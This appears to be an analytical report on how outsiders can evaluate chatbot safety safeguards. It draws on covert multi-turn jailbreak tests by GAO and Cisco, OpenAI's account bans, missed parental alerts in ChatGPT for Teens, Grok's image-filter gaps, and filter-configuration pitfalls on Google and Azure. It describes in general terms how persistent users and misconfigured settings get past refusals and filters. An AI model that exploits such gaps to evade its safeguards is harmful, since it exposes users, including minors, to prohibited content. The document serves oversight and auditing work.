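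The figures for ChatGPT show how much the length of a test could matter. If each of the 325 responses had the same independent 3-in-325 chance of breaking OpenAI's policies, a test of four responses would have found a violation only 4% of the time, compared with 95% for a test of all 325. The investigators built on earlier answers, so the real chances were neither equal nor independent, and a short test might have done even worse.

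Cisco, which makes networking and security products, measured the effect of conversation length more directly in 2026. It tried to obtain prohibited content from 15 models, both with a single message and over several turns. With a single message, the success rate ranged from 2% for the most resistant model to 65% for the least. Over several turns, it ranged from 8% to 88%.

The least resistant model's rate was about 32 times the most resistant model's in the short test and 11 times in the longer one. A short test can therefore overstate how far ahead a resistant model would be against a persistent user. The ranking may also differ between the two tests, including which models come first and last.

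In a hypothetical comparison, Model A always answers the same 10% of forbidden requests and refuses the other 90%, however many times the user tries. Model B has a 5% chance of answering any forbidden request on each attempt.

| Number of turns | Model A gives in | Model B gives in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% |
| 20 | 10% | 64% |

A tester who used single messages would find Model B twice as safe, while one who allowed 20 turns would find it about six times as dangerous. Both results would be correct, but for different users. The first describes someone who gives up after one refusal, and the second describes someone like GAO's investigators.

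Rankings of products should therefore state how many turns the testers allowed and when they stopped. Cisco's figures are also for models, so they may not apply to apps that add filters or suspend accounts. A product built on a weak model might still do well in a 20-turn test if its operator ended the conversation after the third refusal.

### What an ordinary user can obtain

Covert testers use the product as a customer does. GAO ran its tests without the developers' knowledge, so the companies couldn't prepare a special version or watch the accounts more closely. The tests were subject to every safeguard that normally applied to those accounts, including any the investigators didn't know about. To establish that a paying user could get past the combined safeguards, the investigators didn't need to know whether a product had an input filter or whether its model had refused by itself.

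The investigators may not have represented ordinary users well. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that they posed as ordinary users, and Albeu adds that they presented themselves as people with little knowledge of AI. But they used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and they could ask experts which parts were right. Someone without that help might have taken longer or failed to notice an error. A future test could recruit people with no relevant training, give them a fixed number of hours, and have experts judge only what the chatbot had written.

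The answer would still depend on the account, the product version and the time allowed, but a tester can record those conditions. GAO's result can be stated without any theory about hidden safeguards. In spring 2026, people using paid American accounts took less than 12 hours to get each of four leading chatbots to provide information that the companies had tried to withhold.

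## Safeguards that act outside the conversation

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes groups of ChatGPT users who got many of the answers they wanted and later lost their accounts. One group, probably based in Cambodia, ran a fake dating agency that was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages between supervisors and workers, and estimate how much money they could take from each victim. OpenAI banned the accounts, but someone who read only those chats could have concluded that ChatGPT had no safeguard against fraud.

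OpenAI also banned a user with links to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The account still worked about two weeks later, when the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. ChatGPT had also been editing the user's other reports on covert operations, so a reader's view of the safeguards would depend on which part of the history they saw.

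In other cases the individual requests looked harmless. A group that probably operated from China asked ChatGPT where US federal offices were and had it draft emails inviting American officials to paid consultations. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these requests resembled ordinary recruitment, but it suspected an attempt to recruit sources because the users hid behind a fake company and took an interest in geopolitics. A system that reviews whole accounts might detect such a pattern, but a test of five messages gives it very little evidence.

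The report covers only accounts that OpenAI found, so it can't show what share of misuse the company detects. It also gives no ban dates. The main account in an operation linked to the Russian network Rybar was active in August 2025, so its user may have had up to six months before the ban. Another ban followed an investigation that began with a lead from Meta. It shows that OpenAI acts on outside information, but OpenAI's own monitoring might never have found the account.

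### What each safeguard leaves behind

| Safeguard | Trace | Who can see it | When it appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier run on stored conversations | A score or flag on a message or account | The operator | Any time before the operator deletes the conversation |
| Human review | A reviewer's decision | The operator | Hours or days after a flag |
| Account ban | A failed login, perhaps with a notice | The account holder and the operator | Usually after review |
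| Report to police | A referral | The operator and the police | After review, if the case meets the operator's threshold |
| Alert to a parent | An email, text message or push notification | A parent who has linked the account | After review |
| Detect-only filter | A log entry | The operator, or the developer using the filter | At once, though nobody may read it for weeks |
| Silent routing | The name of the model that answered | The operator, and users if the product reveals it | At once |

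A tester can see some of these traces by waiting, as GAO's investigators did with the suspended account. The detection probability for a ban depends on how long the tester keeps checking:

*d* = *b* × (1 − e^(−*w*/*m*))

Here *b* is the chance that the company ever bans the account, *w* is the time the tester spends watching, and *m* is the average delay before a ban. The formula assumes that an account the company will eventually ban has the same chance of being banned each day until the ban happens. If the company eventually bans every such account after an average of ten days, a tester who watches for one day has a 10% chance of seeing the ban, and one who watches for 30 days has a 95% chance.

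Silent routing leaves its trace with the answer, so a tester who doesn't save the trace then won't find it by waiting. After a switch from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, for example, the only trace may be the model name and usage record. Suppose a tester sends 100 forbidden requests, gets 100 answers, and saves only the text. If a safeguard had sent 40 of the requests to a weaker model, the tester would report no interventions instead of 40 and credit the stronger model with 40 answers it didn't write. If the product hides the model name, only the operator can correct either mistake.

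### A ban eight months before an attack

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then took her own life. The broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. According to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), OpenAI had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities".

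Almost all of this comes from OpenAI itself. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026), a page on a Maryland state website, reports the Canadian police confirming only that OpenAI contacted them after the attack. OpenAI's version is still fairly credible because it is so damaging, and a company inventing a safeguard would probably invent one that worked better. OpenAI admits that it reviewed the shooter's account and did not warn the police, and chief executive Sam Altman has apologised for that.

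OpenAI therefore did have a safeguard against violent users, but a later step failed. O'Leary writes that under its revised criteria OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found it today. The criteria no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. OpenAI could have made that change without improving its detection.

OpenAI's system for finding banned users who return also failed to detect a second account, which the company learned of only after the attacker's name became public. The letter doesn't say when she opened the account or what she used it for. It also doesn't say how ChatGPT responded on either account, so the case provides no evidence about whether the model refused her requests.

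### Flagged messages in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents are suing OpenAI. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm and never stopped a conversation. They say the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

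How much this proves depends on where the scores came from. The lawyers write that OpenAI tracked the conversations in real time, but they don't explain how they obtained the figures. OpenAI offers its moderation classifier to developers, so someone could have run the saved messages through it after Adam's death. Those scores would show what the classifier could have detected, but only scores from OpenAI's own logs would show what the company's systems detected at the time. The lawyers also write that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" warning signs, which suggests that this analysis, at least, was hypothetical.

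If the messages were scored at the time, a high threshold for acting can't explain why the conversations continued. Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 scored above 50%, and even a filter that acted only above 90% would have acted on 23. But the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed preparations for suicide, scored 0%. The same system could therefore have detected many messages without blocking them and also missed the most urgent item.

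The lawyers allege that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed the model never to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed suicide. If so, the policy required the conversation to continue, and the criticism should be of the policy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued in its reply to the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death. Those replies would be interventions that anyone with the transcript could count.

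Neither the flags nor the replies told Adam's parents anything. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after he died.

### Testing whether parents receive alerts

Shortly before those controls arrived, the Center for Countering Digital Hate had researchers pose as vulnerable teenagers to test ChatGPT. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders to researchers* quotes the center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, whose first reaction was that "there are no guardrails". He then described them as "barely there", which was more accurate, since the chatbot typically gave warnings before harmful advice. Parents could not receive alerts at that time, so the lack of an alert would not have shown whether OpenAI had detected the conversations.

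A year later, testers could check whether parents received alerts. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for families, evaluated the version for teenagers that OpenAI launched in August 2026. The testers created more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages and no chat history, and linked each one to a parent's account. They then held conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour, all with explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. None of the parent accounts received an alert.

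A missing alert is much better evidence than an answered request. The testers knew where the alert should appear, and OpenAI had stated a target of one hour. Two other accounts that the testers had used for much longer did produce alerts, so they also had something close to a positive control.

| Account | Prompts sent | Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis resource | Alerts | Delay |
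| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure |
| After the launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

The alerts prove that the feature existed and that the testers could receive its messages, but not that it would have worked on the new accounts. Common Sense Media learned from OpenAI that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. OpenAI argued in a statement to Marketplace (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026) that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls became active.

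The testers checked, found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by their interpretation. They didn't publish how many fell into each group, and the upper limit on the alert rate depends heavily on that number. With no alerts from 13 independent accounts, the 95% upper limit is 21%. If only five of the accounts could have produced an alert, the limit rises to 45%. The true limits are probably higher, because the accounts shared four invented personas.

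OpenAI's objection weakens the test as evidence but does less to excuse the company. A parent who links an account during a crisis would reasonably expect the link to work at once, and OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after the testing. Such delays may not be new. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* describes a November 2025 evaluation of the earlier parental controls that found enforcement was delayed.

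Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious any one conversation is. The comparison can't establish that, because the new accounts were also free, while the ones that produced alerts were paid and had probably been linked to a parent for much longer. One alert also fits the theory badly, because it came from a test on August 28, three days after the second round of testing began. Unless the testers had used that account earlier, it had only a few days of history. Repeating the conversations on new free and paid accounts, a day after linking them to a parent, would distinguish between these explanations.

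Even a better test would not show why an alert was missing. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, OpenAI employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, and OpenAI suggested that a technical issue may have delayed some messages. The classifier could have missed the conversation, a reviewer could have decided against an alert, or the message could have failed to arrive. Parents can't tell which of these happened, and the parental controls don't let them read the chats. A parent who gets no alert also can't tell whether there was anything to report.

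### Filters that record without blocking

Companies often test a filter in detect-only mode before letting it block anything. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Uber do this for customer-facing AI assistants. Each assistant has a policy that lists what it may and may not discuss, and a classifier applies the policy to requests and answers. A new policy starts in detect-only mode, which the engineers call shadow mode. It judges a sample of live traffic alongside the active policy, but only the active policy affects what users see. If the new policy performs well, the engineers let it block requests and answers in a limited share of traffic before making it the active policy.

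A request that the new policy would block still gets an answer if the active policy allows it. The log can then contain a "block" decision for a request that was answered. The Uber system also records the final outcome, and anyone checking whether the filter protected users needs to look at both the decision and the outcome. The new policy may also have no entry for a request, because it is applied only to a sample. If that sample were 5% of requests, a tester who sent five would have a 23% chance of finding at least one of them in the new policy's records.

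Pal and colleagues warn that block rates and disagreements between the two policies are not error rates. A filter that blocks 3% of requests could be catching exactly the forbidden ones or flagging requests at random.

Suppose the company behind the homework chatbot tests a new harassment filter on 10,000 requests. The active filter blocks 200 of them, and the new one would block 300, including 180 of the same requests. That leaves 120 requests that only the new filter would block. The logs look the same whether these are cruel rhymes that the active filter missed or harmless questions for an essay about bullying.

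Agreement between the filters can also be misleading. Both filters allow the same 9,680 requests. If 1% of those are forbidden, both filters have missed about 97 forbidden requests, and a count of disagreements would include none of them.

Estimating a filter's error rates requires knowing the right answer for a sample of requests. At Uber, a stronger model judges each interaction without seeing the filter's decision. A separate check then settles the cases where the two disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree. Every message in the researchers' own test set already had a label, so they could calculate error rates directly. With its best policy, the filter allowed 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked and blocked 3.6% of the legitimate ones.

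### Claims that outsiders cannot check

A company can respond to any embarrassing transcript by saying it has monitoring that the tester could not see. The transcript cannot show whether this is true, so the claim deserves little weight without records. Useful records would show when a system first flagged the account, what a reviewer decided, and when the company acted. The dates matter because a company that bans an account the day after a critical article appears may only be reacting to the article.

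A company's failure to produce such records is weak evidence that it did not act in time. Suppose a company that had acted in time would have a 60% chance of publishing proof, and a company that had not would never do so. Silence would then be 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as likely from a company that had not acted in time. The ratio can't be much higher, because companies have other reasons to stay silent, including users' privacy, pending lawsuits and the risk of teaching people how to avoid detection.

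A delayed safeguard prevents harm only if it detects the problem, someone acts on it, and the action comes soon enough to help, so records of detection alone don't show whether anyone was safer. If a company detects 90% of dangerous conversations, acts on half of those, and is in time for a fifth of the cases where it acts, it prevents harm in 9% of dangerous conversations. The company could truthfully report a 90% detection rate, even though a critic could truthfully say that it offers almost no effective protection.

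How quickly a safeguard must act depends on the harm. If a scam would otherwise run for 30 weeks, banning the scammers after three weeks prevents most of the damage. For a teenager in crisis, an alert that takes three days may come too late. Common Sense Media found that with some mental health apps for teenagers, someone phoned a parent within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. A tester who watches the parent's phone and inbox can report that no warning arrived within an hour, regardless of what OpenAI's logs contain.

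## Failures caused by settings, versions and account types

Even a safeguard that immediately and visibly blocks requests can be missing from the system being tested. An update may have broken it, a developer may have turned it off, or testers may have removed it to study the model without it. The company may also apply it only to some products, regions or account types, or may have added it after the test.

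### A bug on accounts registered to minors

In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT had written erotica for accounts registered to minors, including one for a fictional 13-year-old. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by htxt, a South African technology site, blamed "a bug" and said the company was deploying a fix. The spokesperson also cited the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, which limits erotica to narrow contexts such as scientific, historical or news writing.

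OpenAI's written rule makes it unlikely that the company's policy permitted these answers. But "bug" could describe three of the six explanations for an answered request: an update switched a filter off, a filter wasn't checking these conversations, or training left the model too willing to comply.

Sending the same requests from adult accounts would have helped narrow down the cause. The spokesperson described the limit on erotica as applying regardless of the user's age. If adults received the same answers, a general safeguard had failed for everyone, but if only the minors' accounts received them, the cause involved how ChatGPT handled those accounts.

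A system can also put a user in the wrong age group. In *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, Keegan cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's new age-estimation feature classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT could then correctly apply its adult rules to a 15-year-old. If a tester opens five accounts and behaves like a teenager on each, and the errors are independent, there is about a 47% chance that the system treats at least one as an adult. A single bad transcript from such a test could therefore come from a mistaken age estimate, even if the rules for minors worked.

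### Filters that developers control

Developers who build a product on another company's model choose many of the filter settings themselves. Google's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but an earlier version of Google's documentation listed a default that blocked anything with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe. A developer who relied on the default and moved to a newer model could therefore have lost the filter without changing any settings.

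The documentation doesn't always make the default clear. Google Cloud's page on filters lists "off" as the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but the instructions for sending requests further down the same page still list "medium and above".

Developers set the filter for each category of harm separately, and according to Google, any category they don't set keeps the default. If the company behind the homework chatbot turned on the hate speech filter and assumed that it covered bullying, the harassment filter would still be off.

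The same setting can also work differently in two of Google's services. The Gemini API compares only the probability of harm with the threshold, while Google Cloud's API, by default, blocks a reply if either the probability or the severity of harm reaches it. At "medium and above", Google Cloud would block a reply with a low probability but high severity of harm, and the Gemini API would let it through.

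Developer settings don't explain every failure, though. The built-in protections that no developer can disable also cover cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*. If a product built on Gemini gave out prohibited information about weapons, those protections must have failed to block it, whatever settings the developer had chosen.

By contrast, Microsoft's Azure service by default blocks violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm of medium severity or above in both requests and answers, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. Any customer can change the threshold, but turning a filter off or putting it in detect-only mode requires Microsoft's approval, and the group of customers who may apply is closed to new members. A switched-off filter is therefore a less likely explanation for an answered request on Azure than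 on Gemini, but a filter set to block only the most severe content is still quite possible.

Azure's settings can also override one another:

- A developer can attach a different filter configuration to a single request, and it replaces the one that normally applies. Two users of one product could therefore get different filtering. Requests that include images ignore this option and get the default filter.
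- An agent, a program in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, can have its own filter settings. Microsoft specifies that these fully replace the settings of the underlying model. In its example, a developer gives an agent a violence filter for requests and final answers only, so nothing checks what the agent sends to its tools or what they return.
- Some filters that are still in preview have no effect on agents, even when a developer adds them.

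A developer can also get a setting wrong by following the instructions. In mid-2026, Microsoft's overview described the "low" setting as the least restrictive and "high" as the most restrictive. This is backwards, because "low" flags content of low severity and above, while "high" flags only the most severe content. *Configure content filters* correctly treats blocking from low severity upwards as the strictest choice. A cautious developer who trusted the overview and picked "high" would have got the weakest filter short of turning it off.

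Defaults also vary with the type of model. Microsoft checks requests to its Azure OpenAI image generators for profanity and for depictions of public figures, but lists neither check for text models. The default threshold for those image generators is medium, while image models rented through serverless deployments have a stricter default of low. Microsoft offers no content filtering for some other types of model in serverless deployments. "Azure's filter" is therefore too vague a description of what someone has tested.

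### Layers removed for a test

Testers sometimes remove a safeguard on purpose. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran tests with classifiers switched off. When a classifier blocks a request, the trial ends before testers can see what the model would have done. Every classifier misses some requests, so it is useful to know how the model behaves when that happens.

But a run like this can't show that the public product lacks classifiers. The testers would have seen the same answers whether or not the public version had classifiers, so further runs would add no evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' text tests, for example, Pixtral gave 45 harmful answers, and WildGuard cut that number to zero. A news story that reported the 45 answers without mentioning WildGuard would be badly wrong about the system, even though it described the model accurately.

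The public product could behave worse than the model did when tested without classifiers, because it may run a later model or follow different hidden instructions.

### Grok's image limits in January 2026

At the start of 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), to turn photographs of women and sometimes children into sexualised images. xAI responded with a series of limits that covered different ways of accessing the same system.

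On January 9, Grok began telling X users that they needed a paid subscription to create or edit images, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The standalone Grok app stayed free. Thubron's *Grok image generation is now paywalled on X amid AI "undressing" controversy* (2026) reported that the limit on X applied only to requests made in public replies to Grok, and that people without a subscription could still edit images on X's desktop site and in the X app.

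X announced broader restrictions on January 14, as Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. Thubron's *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people* (2026) reports that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. X would also block users from generating such images through the Grok account and Grok on X in places where the images are illegal.

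Journalists and researchers then checked whether Grok still produced sexualized images. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test by nine reporters, and the Ukrainian site dev.ua gives the counts from the test's first round. Thubron reports The Verge's findings. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, covers an analysis by the European nonprofit AI Forensics and a request Euronews sent.

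| Who checked | When in January | What they examined | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters | 14–16 | Private chats with Grok, using the reporters' own photos | Grok met 45 of 55 requests |
| The Verge | About the 15th | X's apps and the websites in the UK, with free accounts | Sexualised edits of real women were still possible |
| AI Forensics | 19 | 2,000 user conversations | An "overwhelming" majority showed nudity or sexual activity |
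| Euronews | 20 | One request to Grok | Grok refused |

None of these results shows that Grok had no safeguards. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing as many sexualised images, so the limits had some effect there. Reuters found that Grok produced such images in private chats, and AI Forensics found that people could still make them through Grok's website and its image and video tool, Grok Imagine.

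X's announcement covered the Grok account and Grok on X, but did not mention the standalone app or Grok's website. A sexualised image from either of those therefore points to a predictable gap in coverage. The Verge's results on X's apps in the UK are harder for the company to explain, because X had said that it would block these images there. UK users saw refusal messages, so a safeguard was probably running but missed some requests.

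The reporters' requests were unlikely to pass as harmless. In 31 cases Grok produced the image despite a warning that the person in the photo was vulnerable, and in 17 it did so after the reporter had said that the image would be used to humiliate someone. However, the timing weakens this evidence, because the first round began on the day of X's announcement. If the new limits took a day or two to reach every user, some of the 45 images may have come from the old configuration.

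Grok has a "spicy mode" designed to make adult content, so much of the nudity in AI Forensics' 2,000 conversations may have been within xAI's rules. This makes the count weaker evidence of failure. A count of images that showed real people would better test the new limits.

Grok's refusal of Euronews's request doesn't show that xAI had fixed the problem by January 20. Grok had not fulfilled 10 of Reuters' 55 requests, so if Euronews's request was similar, it had about an 18% chance of being refused even if xAI had changed nothing. Grok also told Euronews that xAI had installed blocks on such images, but this is poor evidence because Grok may have drawn on news articles rather than any knowledge of its own filters.

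Account type may have mattered too, since SpaceXAI later told GAO that it moderates paid and free users differently. A tester in London with a free account and one in Texas with a subscription could have sent the same photo on the same day and correctly reported opposite results.

### Results that vanish after disclosure

In June 2026, news outlets reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had got ChatGPT to produce graphic and sometimes sexualised images with a request that did not ask for them. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake … Images*, Mindgard reported this to OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the request. After the BBC enquired, OpenAI announced additional safeguards, but the researchers said closely related requests still produced disturbing images.

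If someone repeats Mindgard's original request in July and ChatGPT refuses, OpenAI may have repaired a gap in an existing filter or added one where it had none. The refusal looks the same in both cases. OpenAI said that it already had several layers of safeguards and had added more "against this type of prompt", which is also compatible with both.

Results from before the disclosure could show whether ChatGPT already had a safeguard. If testers had sent it 20 openly graphic image requests in May and it had refused 18, it already had one, and Mindgard's request had got past it. If it had produced all 20 images, a new safeguard in June would be a better explanation. Testers can collect this evidence afterwards only if the old version is still available, so they should try related requests before they notify the company. If the flaw is dangerous, they should keep that delay short.

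Testing related requests is also useful after the disclosure. If Mindgard is right that slightly changed requests still got past the safeguards, OpenAI's new measures were narrow and may have blocked little more than one known request. A tester who repeated only the published example would have overestimated how much OpenAI had fixed.

### Testing Twitter's claim of a bug

Outsiders can sometimes test a company's claim that a failure was a bug. Twitter users had long complained of shadow banning, in which a social network makes an account harder to find without telling its owner. Twitter denied doing this, but in July 2018 it acknowledged some problems and described them as bugs or issues it had since fixed.

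Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, asked whether the pattern of restrictions looked like a bug. In April 2020 they checked more than 2.5 million profiles and counted an account as restricted if it was missing from search suggestions or search results, or if its posts were replaced by a notice that they were unavailable. Anyone can observe these effects, but the method could miss other kinds of restriction, so the true number may have been higher.

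The researchers started from four groups: random users, accounts that a website had labelled as bots, famous accounts, and members of the French parliament. From each account, they followed replies and retweets outward for two steps, building a network of up to 1,123 accounts. In the networks around random users, 2.34% of accounts were restricted, compared with 0.50% in those around the French politicians.

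Their bug hypothesis gave every user the same probability μ of being restricted, with μ set at the observed 0.0234. The probability of finding *k* restricted accounts in a network of *n* is then

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × μ^*k* × (1 − μ)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* accounts from *n*. In one network of 703 accounts, this hypothesis predicts about 16 restricted accounts. The researchers found about 319, and the probability of that result under the formula is roughly 10^−315. Many other networks also had far too many restricted accounts or far too few.

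Under the alternative hypothesis, restrictions spread like an infection. Each account had a 1.5% chance of being restricted at the start, and each restricted account then had a 9.55% chance of passing the restriction on to each neighbour. This fit the finding that accounts with a restricted neighbour were themselves restricted 9.3% of the time, about four times the overall rate. In a network-by-network comparison of the two hypotheses, results that counted as likely were 2.68 times as common under the infection model, and results that counted as unlikely were 5.35 times as common under the bug model.

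The case against a uniform bug is much stronger than the case for an infection. The infection model becomes the bug model when the chance of passing on a restriction is zero, and the researchers tuned it to the same data, so it had an advantage in the comparison. The infection model also describes where restrictions occurred, but not why.

Le Merrer and colleagues rejected only a bug that affects every user with equal probability, and many bugs affect some users more than others. If Twitter's software judged accounts partly by whom they interacted with, a fault in that calculation would produce clusters of affected accounts, as would a deliberate policy against groups of spammers. Twitter's explanation could therefore have been true of a kind of bug that the study did not test.

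Suppose a tester sends a forbidden request to a chatbot from five teenage accounts and five adult ones, and it answers all the teenage accounts and refuses all the adult ones. If the five failures had been spread at random across the ten accounts, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 252. The tester can reasonably rule out a random glitch, but the cause could be either a fault in the code that handles teenage accounts or a decision to leave teenagers unprotected.

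### Telling a fault from a policy

Since the spread of failures across accounts can't settle the question alone, testers need other evidence.

| Evidence | Suggests a fault | Suggests a policy | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | The failure ends soon after the company learns of it | It continues for months after that | Some faults are hard to repair |
| Spread across accounts | Failures are scattered, or begin with an update | Failures match a product, region or account type that the company treats separately | A fault can affect only one account type |
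| Behaviour after notice | The company restores a rule it had already published | The company defends the result or changes the rule | A company may reverse a policy under pressure and call it a fix |
| Internal records | An error report or a failed update | A decision that a manager approved | Outsiders rarely see them |

How long a failure lasts matters mainly after the company learns of it, because an unnoticed fault can last for years. Suppose 80% of companies that want to block some content fix a known failure within a month, compared with 10% of companies that are willing to allow it. A known failure is then 4.5 times as likely to last more than a month at a company that is willing to allow the content (0.9 divided by 0.2).

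*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, June 2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform. xAI had known of the problem for five months, so ignorance could not explain their presence. But a platform can host old images after it has stopped making new ones, and failing to delete them is different from the failure that reporters tested for in January.

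The speed of a response is also easy to overinterpret. After the first limits on Grok, a spokesperson for the British prime minister said they proved that X could "move swiftly when it wants to do so". The fact that xAI restricted image editing within days undermines any claim that it was technically impossible, but doesn't show that anyone had earlier considered such a limit and rejected it.

A company's first repair can be more informative. xAI's first limit applied to public replies but not private editing, which Thubron read as an attempt to keep controversial images out of the public feed. Because the limit depended on what other people could see, it was probably deliberate, though xAI may only have been deciding what to do first in an emergency.

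Records made at the time would be the best evidence. If OpenAI's logs showed that refusals of erotica fell suddenly after an update in April 2025, the company's explanation that a bug was responsible would be convincing. A message from a manager approving the change would be equally convincing evidence against it.

### Whether the cause matters to users

Many people would point out that a failure does no less harm to the person affected if a wrong setting caused it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, reports lawsuits by people who allege that Grok made naked images from photos taken of them as children. A study that Thubron cites estimated that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, compared with an average of 79 an hour on the other leading sites for such content combined.

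The objection is right about both harm and warnings. A parent deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT tonight needs to know what it will currently write. A tester can publish what it wrote, along with the date, product, region and account type, before anyone has worked out the cause. Companies shouldn't be able to delay a warning by arguing over whether to call the problem a "bug" or a "policy".

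The cause of a failure matters when someone has to predict whether it will happen again or in other products. If a homework chatbot wrote a cruel rhyme because an update briefly broke its filter, a school might reasonably use it again after the repair. If the filter was off by default and the developer never turned it on, the school should expect the same kind of rhyme next month and be wary of other homework chatbots built on the same model.

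## Company documents, logs and audits with inside access

The company behind the homework chatbot can look up whether its harassment filter was on, whether the filter covered the phone app, and perhaps what score the filter gave the request for a rhyme. A tester can only guess at these. But the company could also respond to a bad transcript with much weaker evidence, such as its terms of use.

### What each kind of record can establish

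A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model and that describes the tests the developer ran before release. The table lists system cards and four other kinds of inside evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published policy | What the company intended to block | Whether any safeguard enforces the policy |
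| System card | How one version performed before release | Whether the product still runs that version with the same safeguards |
| Configuration record | Which filters were on, and for which apps | Whether they worked on this request |
| Log of the tested request | Which safeguards ran and what they decided | What the user would have received without them |
| Supervised test with the filter on and off | How much the filter changes | Whether the filter was running on the day of the original request |

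A policy helps determine whether the company permitted the answer, but it is not evidence of how the system performs. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes a similar gap in New York's courts. The courts' technology division approves AI tools for staff, but approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. Williams argues that institutions rely on training, checklists and review duties when they have no evidence of how often the tools fail.

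A configuration record can distinguish a filter that was off or didn't cover the phone app from one that checked the rhyme and missed it. If the record lists the filter only for the website, the tester knows why it didn't catch the rhyme in the app. But one setting can override another, as on Microsoft's Azure service, so a record of the overridden setting would be misleading.

The log is the best evidence for explaining a single transcript. Suppose the chatbot's filter logs every message it reads but loses 2% of the entries. A missing entry for the rhyme is 50 times as likely if the filter never read the rhyme as if it did. The ratio is the same for a filter in detect-only mode, and no number of chat transcripts could reveal such a filter. If there is an entry, a score just below the threshold means the filter missed the rhyme, while a detection with no action means the company only recorded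 the detection.

A supervised test is better for judging how much the filter adds to the model's own refusals. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) recommends that assessors examine both how an organisation built and runs a system and the results the system produces, since each provides only partial information.

All this evidence comes from the company, which can choose what to release. For example, nobody outside OpenAI verified its replay of GAO's requests. Records are more convincing when they embarrass the company that releases them, as OpenAI's account of the Tumbler Ridge case did, or when an outsider chooses which ones to see.

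### The case against testing only from outside

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, gave an early and full statement of the argument for inside access. They distinguish several kinds:

- With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
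- White-box access covers everything inside the system, including the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and runs the system, such as code, deployment details and internal test results.

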